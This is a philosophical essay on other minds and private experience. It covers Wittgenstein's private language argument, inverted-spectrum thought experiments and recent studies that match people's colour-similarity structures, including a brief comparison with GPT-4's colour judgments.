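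One could object that nobody in such a world could have learned to talk about pain as we do. Putnam agreed that our way of talking about pain depends on people usually showing it, but he thought it was a confusion to treat the conditions for talking about pain as conditions for pain to exist.

A logical behaviourist could also say that the X-world story is untestable and therefore nonsense. Putnam thought that people call hypotheses untestable too quickly. A favourite example is the hypothesis that everything doubled in size overnight, but if the speed of light stayed the same, light would seem to have slowed to half its old speed. The hypothesis that X-worlders feel pain is testable too. Scientists might discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and learn to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts. If they pointed the decoder at an X-worlder and it produced complaints of pain in coherent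 English, chance could hardly explain the result.

The behaviourist may reply that we have tested the decoder only on ourselves, and that X-worlders might be different. Putnam compared this to astronomers identifying cadmium in the sun from lines in the spectrum of sunlight. Nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check that it produces the same lines there. Astronomers rely on the rest of physics and the lack of any likely alternative, and he thought verification in science works this way. Further evidence could also change our minds. He imagined a second kind of wave, found only in X-worlders, that decodes into laughter at the Earth people fooled by the fake V-waves.

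This refutes any behaviourism that considers only what people say and do. Carnap could count V-waves as a physical reaction, since his translation allowed any perceivable one. But then the translation of "A is in pain" would get longer every time someone invented an instrument, and we would have to say that the inventors had changed what the sentence means. The polio example shows why such a change in meaning is implausible. The inventors seem instead to have found a new way to learn something we already wanted to know.

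### Two arguments for other minds

If "He is in pain" is about more than what shows, we need a reason to believe it. The traditional argument, which philosophers associate with John Stuart Mill, is from analogy. When I burn my hand, I feel pain, and then I cry out. I see other people burn their hands and cry out. Their bodies are like mine, so I infer that they also feel pain in between.

The usual complaint is that this argument generalises from a single case. If I opened one suitcase at an airport and found a trombone, I would not conclude that every suitcase contained one. Wittgenstein asked, "how can I generalize the one case so irresponsibly?" The argument is a little stronger than that, since I have observed thousands of my own pains, with many causes and effects. But they all belong to one person, and I can never check the conclusion by observing someone else's pain.

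An argument to the best explanation does not depend on counting cases. Other people avoid what has hurt them, ask for painkillers, and describe their headaches in detail to doctors who have never had similar ones. The hypothesis that they have experiences explains all this at once, much as the presence of cadmium in the sun explains lines in its spectrum. A sceptic can answer that brain processes without experience would explain it equally well. But the same sort of brain processes explain my own behaviour, and I do have experiences. To make myself the only exception, I would have to suppose a difference between my brain and everyone else's that nobody has found. Putnam's rule is that if a creature is like a human being in pain in every respect known to be relevant, we should not suppose without a reason that it differs in unknown ones.

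I think this is a good reason to believe that other people feel pain. It combines the two arguments by using my own case to show that such brains come with experience, then using simplicity to extend the conclusion to others. It is weaker for creatures whose bodies and brains are less like ours, since we know less about which differences matter.

Both arguments assume that I already understand the conclusion. On the usual account, I understand it because another person's pain is the same thing that I have when I am in pain. Wittgenstein questioned this account. Volker Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, recalls Wittgenstein's comparison with "It is five o'clock on the sun". We know what five o'clock is here, but we can't explain the sentence by adding that it is the same time on the sun as it is here at five o'clock, because we have not said what would make it any time at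 all there. Unlike that sentence, "He is in pain" plainly has a use. Wittgenstein wanted to know where that use comes from, if people don't get it by extending a word for something they have each found in themselves.

### A diary that only one person could read

Wittgenstein answered this question in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. He asked whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in secret code is not private in this sense, because a clever enough reader could break the code. A language with one surviving speaker is not private either, because others could still learn it.

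His main example is a diary in which someone records a sensation. Commentators disagree about almost every step, and the version below draws mainly on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* entry.

1. You have a sensation that does not show in any way and that you cannot describe to anyone. You decide to write "S" in a diary whenever it comes back.
2. You cannot define "S" in words, so you try to define it by concentrating on the sensation as you write the sign, as if you were pointing inwards.
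3. This gives "S" a meaning only if it settles what will count as using "S" correctly later.
4. A week later you write "S" again. Suppose you mean the kind of sensation you are having now. Then you cannot be wrong, so you have not said anything about the sensation. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct".
5. Suppose you mean the kind of sensation you had last week. Any two sensations are alike in some ways and unlike in others, and concentrating did not settle which likenesses matter. You may seem to remember what you meant, but that helps only if you meant something definite.
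6. There is therefore no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to, and "S" means nothing, even to you.

Wittgenstein said that appealing to memory, as the fifth step does, is like buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure its reports are true.

The argument relies on what Wittgenstein said earlier in the book about pointing. If an adult points at a blue cup and says "blue", a child might take the word to name the cup, its shape or its material. She understands because she already has some idea of what sort of thing the adult is naming. Schlick had thought that explanations of meaning end in pointing, but pointing depends on this kind of background. The diarist has none, and may not even call S a "sensation", because that word belongs to the language everyone shares.

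On the reading above, the diarist would fail even with a perfect memory, because the ceremony of writing in the diary never established anything to remember. Many readers have instead taken the argument to be that memory is unreliable, so the diarist can never be sure that today's sensation matches last week's. But that argument would also count against naming a tree or using a public word, since people can misremember which tree they named or what the word means.

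Wittgenstein then gave "S" a use. Suppose the diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now predict rises in his blood pressure without the instrument, and "S" can mean something like "the feeling I get when my blood pressure goes up". But then other people can understand it too. Whether the feeling is "really" the same each time makes no difference to this use, as long as it seems the same and the prediction comes true.

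The argument is about sensations that have no connection to behavior others can see, so it doesn't count against an ordinary diary of headaches. People with headaches hold their heads, lie down and avoid bright light, and they learned the word "headache" from others who could see them doing so.

### The beetle in the box

In Wittgenstein's other famous example, everyone in a community has a box and says there is a "beetle" in it. Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, the contents might keep changing, or some boxes might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, it would not be to name the thing in the box.

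Ivo Coelho (2009), in *The Private Language Argument*, argues that the example does not describe our real situation but shows what would follow if the word "pain" worked like a label on a hidden object. The object would then drop out of the discussion. Since pain obviously does matter when we talk about it, the label theory must be wrong. People often read the example instead as a claim that sensations don't matter, or that we can't talk about them, but Wittgenstein is clearly not denying that people have sensations. When an imaginary critic in the *Philosophical Investigations* asks him to admit that pain behaviour with pain differs from pain behaviour without it, he replies, "What greater difference could there be?" He also says, less helpfully, that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

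That separates Wittgenstein from Carnap, who offered a translation and treated the feeling as an image that accompanies the words. Wittgenstein offered no translation and thought that someone who says "I'm in pain" is usually expressing the pain, much as a cry does, rather than reporting what they found by looking inside. The listener responds with sympathy or suspicion, usually without first inferring that an object exists.

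Unlike pain, the beetle in the example doesn't do anything, and this weakens the example. If everyone's beetle scratched at the lid before a storm, people might say "My beetle is restless" when they brought in the washing. The word "beetle" would then have a public use, and it could still name whatever was in the box doing the scratching, just as "polio" named a disease before anyone had found the virus. Someone with an empty box would soon notice the lack of scratching. Since pains have causes and effects, "pain" can name a hidden state in the same way. But people could use "beetle" in the same way even if their beetles had different colours, as long as the colour had no effect on the scratching. So the example casts more doubt on any quality of pain that makes no difference to what pain does than on the idea that "pain" can name an inner state.

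### Is this the verification principle again?

The diarist cannot tell whether he is using "S" correctly, so "S" is said to have no meaning. This reasoning sounds like the verification principle. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made this charge in *Private Languages* (1964) against a version of the argument by Norman Malcolm, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein. She didn't think Wittgenstein should get the credit or the blame for it. As Coelho reports her objection, the argument starts from the premise that using a word means following a rule, and that a rule exists only if someone could break it without realising. The next step is that this is possible only if another person could find out. That step treats the existence of a mistake as if it depended on whether it could be discovered.

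The British philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that the argument Thomson attacked is not in the *Investigations*. On his reading, the diarist's problem is how to know what he means by "S", not how to tell whether a sensation is S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and asks whether he gave the sign a meaning at all. If two children push pebbles around a table without having agreed on any rules, and one accuses the other of an illegal move, a referee couldn't settle the matter because there is nothing to be right or wrong about. If the diarist is in the same position, no standard of correctness exists for his use of "S", and the argument doesn't need a verificationist premise.

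There is also some evidence that Wittgenstein rejected the principle by the time he was working on these questions. In lectures of 1946–47 he discussed the biographer Lytton Strachey's imaginative account of what Queen Victoria was thinking as she died. According to the philosopher Peter Geach, who attended, Wittgenstein expressly denied that the account was meaningless because nobody could verify it. It had a meaning through its connection with our ordinary practice of describing people's thoughts, just as a chess move sketched on a few squares of scrap paper does through its connection with the game. But Munz also prints other students' notes, which are less clear. In one set, Wittgenstein asks what sense Strachey's words could have if Strachey could not conceivably have known what the Queen was thinking.

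In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a different reading, in which the private diary is a special case of a problem about all rules. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both functions, and so does anything that went through your mind, since you never thought about this sum. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant "plus". We may still say that you did, because your answers agree with those of a community that checks them. Someone considered in isolation has no community to agree with, so a private language is impossible.

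This moves the argument further from Thomson's charge, because the sceptic lets us know everything about your behaviour and your mind and still finds nothing that settles what you meant. But Kripke's solution explains meaning by the conditions in which a community allows people to assert something, rather than those in which it would be true, which is close to the view Thomson objected to. Kripke's reading also fits Wittgenstein's text badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wittgenstein calls the paradox about rules a misunderstanding one paragraph after stating it, and that if Kripke were right, the later discussion of the diary would be superfluous.

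### Ayer's Crusoe

Ayer defended private languages in a 1954 symposium with Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees, which Munz says began the debate. Ayer argued that a sign can mean something to one person even if nobody else could understand it. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who is alone on his island before he has learned to speak, and thought he could invent words for the birds and trees around him. Peter Asaro (1994), in *A Case for Private Language*, notes that on Ayer's view this language is solitary only because nobody else is there, and could become social. Ayer saw no reason why Crusoe, if he could name birds without help, couldn't also name his sensations.

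Defenders of Wittgenstein can accept that Crusoe could name birds on his own but deny that he could name his sensations the same way. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains that a visitor could learn Crusoe's words by watching what he applies them to, and could make sense of the idea that he had used one wrongly. A parrot has its colour and shape whatever Crusoe thinks, so he can be wrong about it even if no visitor ever comes. It is less clear what he could be wrong about when he names a sensation that has no outward signs.

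Ayer replied that every check has to stop somewhere. If I doubt my memory of when a train leaves, I can look at the timetable, but then I have to recognise the figures on the page. I could ask someone else to read them, but then I would have to recognise her words. In the end I rely on recognising something without a further check. Ayer thought that if this is acceptable for a printed figure, it should be acceptable for a sensation.

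This is a strong answer to anyone who demands an outside check for every use of a word, but it doesn't show that the diarist has given "S" a meaning. Still, he may have more to check his entries against than Wittgenstein allowed. Suppose he names several sensations and notices that S usually comes just before T, and that U follows about an hour later. If he writes "S" one day and neither T nor U follows, he might reasonably decide that he had made a mistake. He would then have distinguished being right from seeming right using only his own experience. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn proposed something like this. Crispin Wright, also British, replied that a private linguist would find too few interesting generalisations, but *Private Languages and Private Theorists* (2004) argues that Wright underestimated both the data and the range of theories available.

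The two sides disagree about whether experiences are alike or different independently of the words we have for them. C. W. K. Mundle, whose objections Coelho discusses, thought it obvious that we first recognise a similarity and then name it. Rhees held that without a language there is no answer to the question "similar in what respect?" If Mundle is right, a sensation might belong to a definite kind before anyone names it, as a lump of gold did before there was chemistry, and the diarist could use "S" for that kind. The objection that he cannot check his use of "S" would then need the verification principle after all, which it would not need if Rhees is right. I find it hard to believe that a baby's hunger and a baby's earache are alike or different only because adults have words for them. But this leaves open whether concentrating on an earache is enough to pick out one of the many kinds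 it belongs to, such as aches, throbbing sensations or unpleasant sensations.

Most people who wonder about the private side of experience already speak a public language, so their position is easier than the diarist's. L. C. Holborow suggested that someone might use "pain" in the ordinary way and also recognise a special type of pain that she cannot describe to others. Coelho doubts that this makes sense if no description is possible, but accepts that she could mark finer differences by comparing the sensation with ones that have public names. A wine taster does something similar when he calls a wine "flinty".

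### Hacker against "what it is like"

The Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, thinks confusions about privacy have ruined most modern writing on consciousness. Descartes and Locke held that people get their idea of pain just by having pains and attending to them, and that nobody else can really know about those pains. Hacker says this commits them to a private language, which he calls a "fatal flaw". He uses further arguments about what it makes sense to say against philosophers today. His main target is Thomas Nagel, the American philosopher who proposed in 1974 that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it.

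Hacker denies that most experiences feel like anything. Severe pain is awful and the scent of roses is pleasant, but seeing lamp posts on a walk is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. He thinks we tell experiences apart by what they are experiences of. Smelling lilac may be exactly as pleasant as smelling roses, but the experiences differ because one is of lilac and the other of roses.

Hacker also thinks that Nagel's phrase is bad grammar. If someone asks "What was it like to win?", you might say "It was wonderful", but not "It was like wonderful". This shows that there was something winning was for you, namely wonderful, but not that there was something it was *like*. We can ask what it is like for a woman, as opposed to a man, to be a soldier, but not what it is like for a bat to be a bat, since nothing else could be one. He ends by challenging people who study consciousness to show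 what is wrong with these arguments or admit that their subject is nonsense.

We can easily accept the grammatical point, drop "like", and say that an experience is some way for the person who has it, which is nearly what Hacker allows. Instead of asking what it is like for a bat to be a bat, we can ask whether a bat feels anything when an echo comes back. Hacker says that sentient creatures enjoy some experiences and dislike others, while bricks and printers do not. Nagel's phrase was meant to mark this difference, and people can still ask why it exists.

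Hacker's claim that most experiences have no character depends on using "character" to mean whether we like or dislike something. Nagel's followers also use it to mean how things look, sound and taste. If you keep one hand in cold water and the other in hot water for a minute, then put both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The two feelings differ, even though the water is the same and you may not care about either feeling. Hacker could say that one is an experience of warmth and the other of coolness, but then he would be describing how the water feels, which is what the people he criticises were talking about.

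Another of Hacker's arguments threatens the idea that people know things about their own experience that science cannot tell them. In his view, nobody knows that they are in severe pain. We can speak of certainty only where doubt makes sense, and a person in severe pain can't doubt it. She isn't ignorant of her pain either, because there is nothing here to know or fail to know, and "I know I'm in pain" just means that she really is. But we do say that a woman who hides her headaches knows about them and her husband does not. Doubt also makes sense when a pain is mild. A patient at the dentist may wonder whether she is feeling pain or only pressure, then pay attention and decide that it is pain. By Hacker's own standard she can then know that it is, and it would be strange if she stopped knowing it when the pain got worse.

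## Could your red be my green?

In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke imagined two men looking at a violet and a marigold. The violet gives the first man the experience that the marigold gives the second, and vice versa. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both can tell the flowers apart. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, "because one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". He argued that neither man has a false idea of the flowers, since each man's experiences distinguish violets from marigolds equally well.

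Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum, though only the experience of colour is inverted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* entry points out that Locke's two men have differed since birth, speak the same language and, on the natural reading, behave exactly alike. Colour blindness does show in behaviour, because a colour-blind person sooner or later fails to tell apart two things that others can.

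Schlick took up the problem in *Positivism and Realism*, a 1932 essay that Ayer later included in his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). In Schlick's example, an observer looks at two pieces of green paper at once and sees that they match, so "These look the same to me" has a clear meaning. She then shows one piece to a second observer, who agrees that it is yellower than the carpet, bluer than the billiard cloth and darker than a certain plant. Schlick pointed out that even complete agreement shows only that the two observers' experiences are ordered in the same way. The paper might give the second observer the experience that she calls "red". It might even give him something like her experience of a musical tone, provided that his tones had the same arrangement as her colours.

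So far Schlick agreed with Locke. Many philosophers added that the two observers very probably have the same experience, though nobody can be certain. Schlick denied that there was anything to be uncertain about. We can check only whether people's statements and other behaviour agree, so on the verification principle this agreement is all that "They have the same experience" can mean. He called the further claim that the experiences match in quality "not false, but meaningless".

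Connecting a woman's nervous system to a man's by cable, so that she receives his sensations, would not by itself settle the question. Schlick argued that she would still be comparing two experiences of her own, not hers with his. He was right that she could not inspect his experience directly. The cable might still give her indirect evidence, as we can learn by telephone what someone in another city sounds like. But we can check a telephone by visiting the speaker. To treat what she sees as a sign of what he sees, she would have to know that the cable changes nothing on the way, and that seems to require the comparison she wanted the cable for. At most, it could add to a case that rests on other evidence.

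Schlick thought that "the same colour" needs a new definition when we apply it to two people, just as "at the same time" needed one for distant events. The comparison is imperfect because observers in relative motion can get different results from Einstein's test for simultaneity, but nobody has found that two people's colours match on one good test and differ on another.

### An overnight switch

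The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1982) tried to reach Locke's case from one that a verificationist can accept. Wittgenstein had described someone who says that everything red looks blue to him today, and everything blue looks red. Glowing coal looks cold to him and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe this man, because he has always used "red" and "blue" as we do. He is comparing his own experiences on two different days, so he doesn't need to look into anyone else's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from here in four steps:

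1. A person's colours could switch overnight, and she would notice.
2. If that is possible, she could learn to call glowing coal "red" again, while remembering that it used to look different.
3. If that is possible, she could then forget how things used to look. She would now use colour words as she did before the switch, and nothing she said or did would reveal it.
4. If that is possible, someone else could have been in her final condition from birth, and nobody could tell him apart from other people by his behaviour.

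Block tells a fuller version in *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007), which the philosopher Peter Ross retells in *Spectrum Inversion*. You choose to have an operation that exchanges red and green. The next day, strawberries look the way limes used to. After a few years you start calling them red to fit in, which takes effort at first but later doesn't. Decades later you still remember that they once looked different. Ten years after that, you develop amnesia and forget the operation and your whole life before it. Block tells the story about you so that you can ask yourself at each stage how the strawberries look.

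Dennett resists the second and third steps. Suppose you call coal "red" without thinking, because of how it looks, but you seem to remember that it once looked different. Your colours may still be switched, or they may have switched back as you adapted, in which case your memory is wrong. Dennett asks why you should be so confident that your memory is right. After the amnesia the problem is worse, because you no longer have even a doubtful memory to go by. So the patient may not be able to settle the matter alone, but she is not the only source of evidence. If the surgeons crossed certain nerve fibres and found them still crossed fifty years later, with the same effects further along in the brain, that would support her memory.

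Block had designed an earlier story, "Inverted Earth" (1990), to avoid this doubt. On Inverted Earth everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are reversed too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Kidnappers put inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there while you sleep. The lenses cancel the difference, so you notice nothing when you wake up. Block argues that after fifty years among these people your word "red" means green, as theirs does. Things still look the same to you, but your experiences now stand for different colours. Nobody has to compare a new look with a remembered one. But the story shows less about Locke's question, because it separates how a colour looks from what it represents without showing that colours could look different to two people in the same surroundings.

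The fourth step moves from one person to two, and someone can accept the first three steps without accepting it. Shoemaker called the claim that we can compare the qualities of experiences only within one mind the "Frege-Schlick view", after Schlick and the German logician Gottlob Frege. It makes perfect sense to say that tomatoes look red to most people, so anyone who holds this view is in the awkward position of having to deny that looking red is a quality of experience in the relevant sense.

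Block also denies that "red" expresses such a quality, but for the opposite reason. He thinks people who use the word correctly might have experiences with different qualities. On his account, a normal perceiver is someone who learned colour words in the normal way, and normal perceivers in normal conditions see colours accurately. After the amnesia you therefore count as normal again, although your colours are still reversed. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong disagreed. He argued that if the population were evenly split between two opposite ways of seeing colours, one half would be wrong about the colours of things, and we could not tell which half by counting people.

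The fourth step looks more plausible when we consider the brain. Suppose that, before your amnesia, scientists study how your brain processes colour after the operation, and find a man who was born with the same arrangement. You can tell them that strawberries now look to you the way limes used to. If the way things look to you depends on your brain, the simplest hypothesis is that strawberries look that way to him too. By Putnam's rule about pain, we would need a reason to suppose that the same kind of brain produces one quality in you and another in him. An ordinary inference therefore takes us from a comparison within one life to a comparison between two people. A follower of Schlick cannot reject this inference merely because it is uncertain. He has to say that its conclusion is meaningless, but the argument was supposed to test whether such claims are meaningless.

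### Why the colours do not trade places neatly

Locke and Schlick both assumed that two people's colours could differ in quality without any difference in order. Whether human colours could do this is partly a question for colour scientists, who often arrange hues in a circle around four "unique" hues: red, green, blue and yellow. Each unique hue has a pure shade that does not look like a mixture, such as a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Orange, by contrast, always looks both reddish and yellowish. Red lies opposite green, and blue lies opposite yellow. The simplest inversion turns the circle by 180 degrees, swapping each hue with its opposite. If the circle were perfectly regular and colours differed only in hue, the turn would preserve all the relations between colours.

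But colours also differ in lightness and in saturation, which is how vivid they are. Arranging them by all three features gives a lopsided solid, because the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are much darker. After a half-turn, a woman would therefore judge the most vivid blues to be lighter than the most vivid yellows, and a paint chart would reveal her error. People can also tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The half-turn exchanges these two ranges, so some purples that other people can distinguish would look the same yellowish green to her, and she would confuse them. Smaller turns would be detectable too. If the circle turned by 45 degrees, pure red would look orange to her, and she would say it looked like a mixture.

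Locke was therefore wrong about this kind of inversion, at least if the inverted person is otherwise like the rest of us. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer (1999) identified three other exchanges that avoid the problem with vivid yellow, but each meets further objections:

- Red could change places with green, while blue and yellow stay where they are. But the range between blue and red is unusually wide. The Munsell colour system, which spaces five main hues evenly, puts purple there as a hue of its own. This wide range would have to change places with the narrower one between blue and green.
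- Blue could change places with yellow, and black with white. Light, vivid yellow then changes places with dark, vivid blue, which solves the original problem. But dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour from yellow, whereas dark blue still looks blue. The inverted person should find a break among the blues where others see none.
- All three pairs could change places at once. Brown still causes trouble, and so does pink. A pale bluish red is pink, which looks quite different from the vivid colour, but a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one.

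It may also matter that red seems warm and blue cool, unless we simply learn this from fire and water. Some of this asymmetry also appears in the brain. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color*, a study of primates, reports that red and blue surfaces caused stronger responses in the primary visual cortex than green and yellow ones. In the brain-imaging data, the response to red was nearly twice the response to green. If someone's signals for red and green were swapped before they reached this area, a scan would presumably show a stronger response to green.

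Some philosophers have responded by proposing other examples of undetectable inversion. Shoemaker suggested a person who sees only black, white and grey, whose light and dark shades could change places. Block suggested creatures much like us whose colour space is symmetrical. He was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a full functional description of a mental state leaves nothing out. If two creatures could fit the same functional description and still see different colours, functionalism would be false. Functionalists can deny that such a pair is possible, and David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible space of qualities is asymmetrical. Shoemaker thought functionalism could explain the similarities and differences among colours, but not how each one looks.

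These imaginary creatures matter for Schlick's claim about meaning, although imagining them cannot show whether your red is my green. He held that a difference in quality without a difference in order is nonsense for any observer, so he has to explain why a story about people who see in black and white appears to make sense.

Smaller differences between people do exist. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which light looked purely green, with no blue or yellow in it. The answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. This is a large spread, because a light 15 nanometres from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. A light of 505 nanometres could therefore look yellowish to someone at one end of the range and bluish to someone at the other, though all these people would pass the usual tests for normal colour vision. Differences in the lens and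 in the pigments of the light-sensitive cells explain some of the variation. A follower of Schlick can accept the finding, because the difference shows in what people report. But it also means that people who agree that grass is green may not see quite the same green.

### Matching colours without names

The lopsided shape of colour space makes an inversion harder to hide and gives researchers a way to look for one. Suppose you rate how different three colours look to you. You rate the difference between red and orange as 2, red and blue as 6, and orange and blue as 7. Another person rates the same colours but labels them X, Y and Z. She rates the difference between Y and Z as 2, X and Z as 6, and X and Y as 7. Only one matching fits. Y belongs to both her closest pair and her most distant pair, as orange does for you, so Y is your orange. Z must then be your red and X your blue. If all three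 differences were equal, all six possible matchings would fit equally well.

Real ratings never agree perfectly, so a computer program looks for the matching with the smallest error. If D¹ᵢⱼ is your distance between colours i and j, and π(i) is the colour that the program matches with i, the error is the sum over all pairs of

(D¹ᵢⱼ − D²π(i)π(j))²

where D² stands for the other person's distances. In the example, the right matching has an error of 0. If we match your red with her Y and your orange with her Z, the three pairs contribute 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.

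The program isn't given the colours on the two sheets, so it can reveal some inversions. Suppose red paper gives the woman the experience that orange paper gives you, and orange paper gives her the one you get from red. She will then rate red and blue at 7 and orange and blue at 6, and the program will match her red with your orange. An ordinary comparison would assume that her red corresponds to yours and would show only a small disagreement. But if her experiences differ from yours and the distances are the same, the program will match red with red and show nothing unusual.

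In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues applied this method to 93 colours. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, which they checked with an online test. Each person rated the similarity of at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to map one person's colours. The researchers therefore combined the ratings within groups of 128 people and estimated one set of distances for each group. There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours with each other, so the program could not try them all. It searched from 200 starting points, using a version of the method that gives each possible match a probability, and kept the result with the least error.

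The researchers repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each kind of comparison. They did not look at which colours the program had matched until afterwards. The average results were as follows.

| Groups compared | Likeliest match was the same colour | Same colour was among the five likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
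| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Many of the 93 colours are close neighbours, and the program often confused one shade with another very like it, which helps explain why the rate was only 51 per cent. It did far worse when it compared typical groups with colour-blind ones. In the pair the researchers describe in detail, the two sets of distances were still broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.66. But reddish and greenish colours lay close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical one, which was probably enough to prevent a match.

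More data would not have helped if human colour space had been symmetrical. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tried the same kind of matching on nine evenly spaced hues from a standard computer model of colour. In this model, turning the circle of hues by one place leaves every distance between them unchanged, so a program cannot distinguish the true matching from the rotated ones. Giving it 64 times as many attempts made almost no difference. When they used people's judgments of nine such colours, the program found the right matching every time once it had enough attempts. People's judgments are lopsided even where the model is regular, so rotating the colours changes the distances and the program can detect the difference.

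The results are strong evidence that groups of people with typical vision share an order of colours, but weaker evidence about individuals. If two or three people in each group experienced colours unusually, the averages would hide it. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgments before they could match individuals reliably. They also acknowledge that people may rate colours partly from what they know about them rather than how they look. This is a reasonable worry, but it can't be the whole explanation, because colour-blind people learn the same colour words as everyone else and their ratings still form a different pattern.

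### The same tune in another key

The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to the idea that people whose colours have the same structure must have the same experiences. If red looks different to you, every other colour may look different too, and the structure may still be the same. Similarly, moving a tune to another key changes every note but keeps the intervals between them. Allen is answering research by Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and others, who also led the study of 93 colours. In that study, however, they claimed less than he attributes to them, writing that a shared structure is necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient.

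Both sides use language models to make this point. Some of the same researchers had compared people's colour judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that the model's colours could be matched with those of people with typical vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a match rate of only 1.08 per cent between GPT-4 and colour-blind people. The researchers don't claim that GPT-4 is conscious, and nobody concludes from these results that it sees colours as a person with typical vision does. So a system can reproduce the order of human colours without giving us any reason to think it shares their quality.

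People also have similar brains, and Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, studied how far this similarity extends to colour. They scanned the brains of people looking at red, green and yellow. Researchers could already tell from a scan which colour someone was seeing, but only after studying the same person's brain. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*, Bannert and Bartels could predict the colour by comparing a person's scan with scans of other people. The study was small. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* reports that it tested 15 people with normal colour vision, using three colours at two levels of brightness, and that the scanner measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss finer differences. Bannert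 said, "We can't say that one person's red looks the same as another person's red."

A follower of Schlick would say that these experiments have answered the only real question. If "They see the same red" means that people's reactions agree, we now know quite precisely how far they agree, and a brain scan just records one more reaction. Bannert's caution would be unnecessary, because no further question would remain. The University of Tokyo, announcing the study of 93 colours, called the question "impossible to answer at present". The follower would object to "at present", which suggests that a better experiment might one day answer the question.

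An opponent would treat the same results as evidence about how colours look to people. The matching study makes it unlikely that many people have an inversion that disturbs the order of colours. The scans are relevant to the remaining possibility, a difference that leaves the order intact. Shoemaker identifies the quality of a colour experience with a property of the brain, and Ross reports that Block does too. On this view, Locke's question is a difficult one for neuroscientists. Similar brain responses to red make it more likely that red looks similar to different people, and more detailed scans could strengthen or weaken the case.

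The philosopher Austen Clark goes further and argues that explaining all the likenesses and differences among colours would also explain how each colour looks, leaving no separate question about quality. Critics answer that we might explain why red is more like orange than like green without explaining why red looks the way it does. The lopsidedness of colour space supports Clark's view, because it makes each colour's position unique. But a unique position in an order need not determine what occupies it, as the tune in another key shows.

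Schlick's best reply would be that we understand a change of key only because one listener can hear both versions, while nobody can see through two people's eyes. Wittgenstein's "five o'clock on the sun" also shows that familiar words can lose their meaning in a new setting. But Block's patient can compare both versions for as long as her memory lasts, and she can explain exactly what has changed. When we ask whether strawberries look that way to her neighbour, we are asking about the same kind of difference, and the similarity of their brains gives us a reason to prefer one answer to another. On present evidence, people with typical vision probably see much the same red, apart from small shifts like the ones Hurvich measured in green.

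## Can there be facts about an experience that its subject cannot report?

To compare how strawberries look before and after her operation, Block's patient has to remember how they used to look. Her memory connects the two experiences much as Schlick's cable was meant to connect two people, and it could distort them in the same way. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett concluded that, without outside help, people are no better placed to detect a change in their own qualia than to compare their qualia with someone else's.

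### Two coffee tasters

Dennett imagined two men, Chase and Sanborn, who taste coffee for Maxwell House and make sure that its flavour stays the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed and that he would still love the old taste, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or with some later stage of tasting. The other tasters agree that the coffee has not changed.

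Either man could be wrong about himself. The taste may have changed for Chase so slowly that he never noticed. Sanborn's standards may have risen while nostalgia improved his memory of the coffee, much as people who visit their old classroom are surprised at how small the desks are. It is also possible that both the taste and the standards changed a little for each man.

Some tests would help. We could give Chase coffees, teas and wines to taste blind, then again a few minutes later. If he can't recognise them, we have little reason to trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If he does well, and also knows a lot about styles of coffee, his story becomes more believable. Physiologists could look for damage early in the pathways that lead from Sanborn's tongue to his judgments, and finding it would support Sanborn's story. Dennett mentions a similar discovery about vision. In some drawings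 people see edges that are not there, and many researchers thought this was an effect of judgment. Then a team found neurons at a fairly early stage of visual processing that respond to illusory edges as strongly as to real ones.

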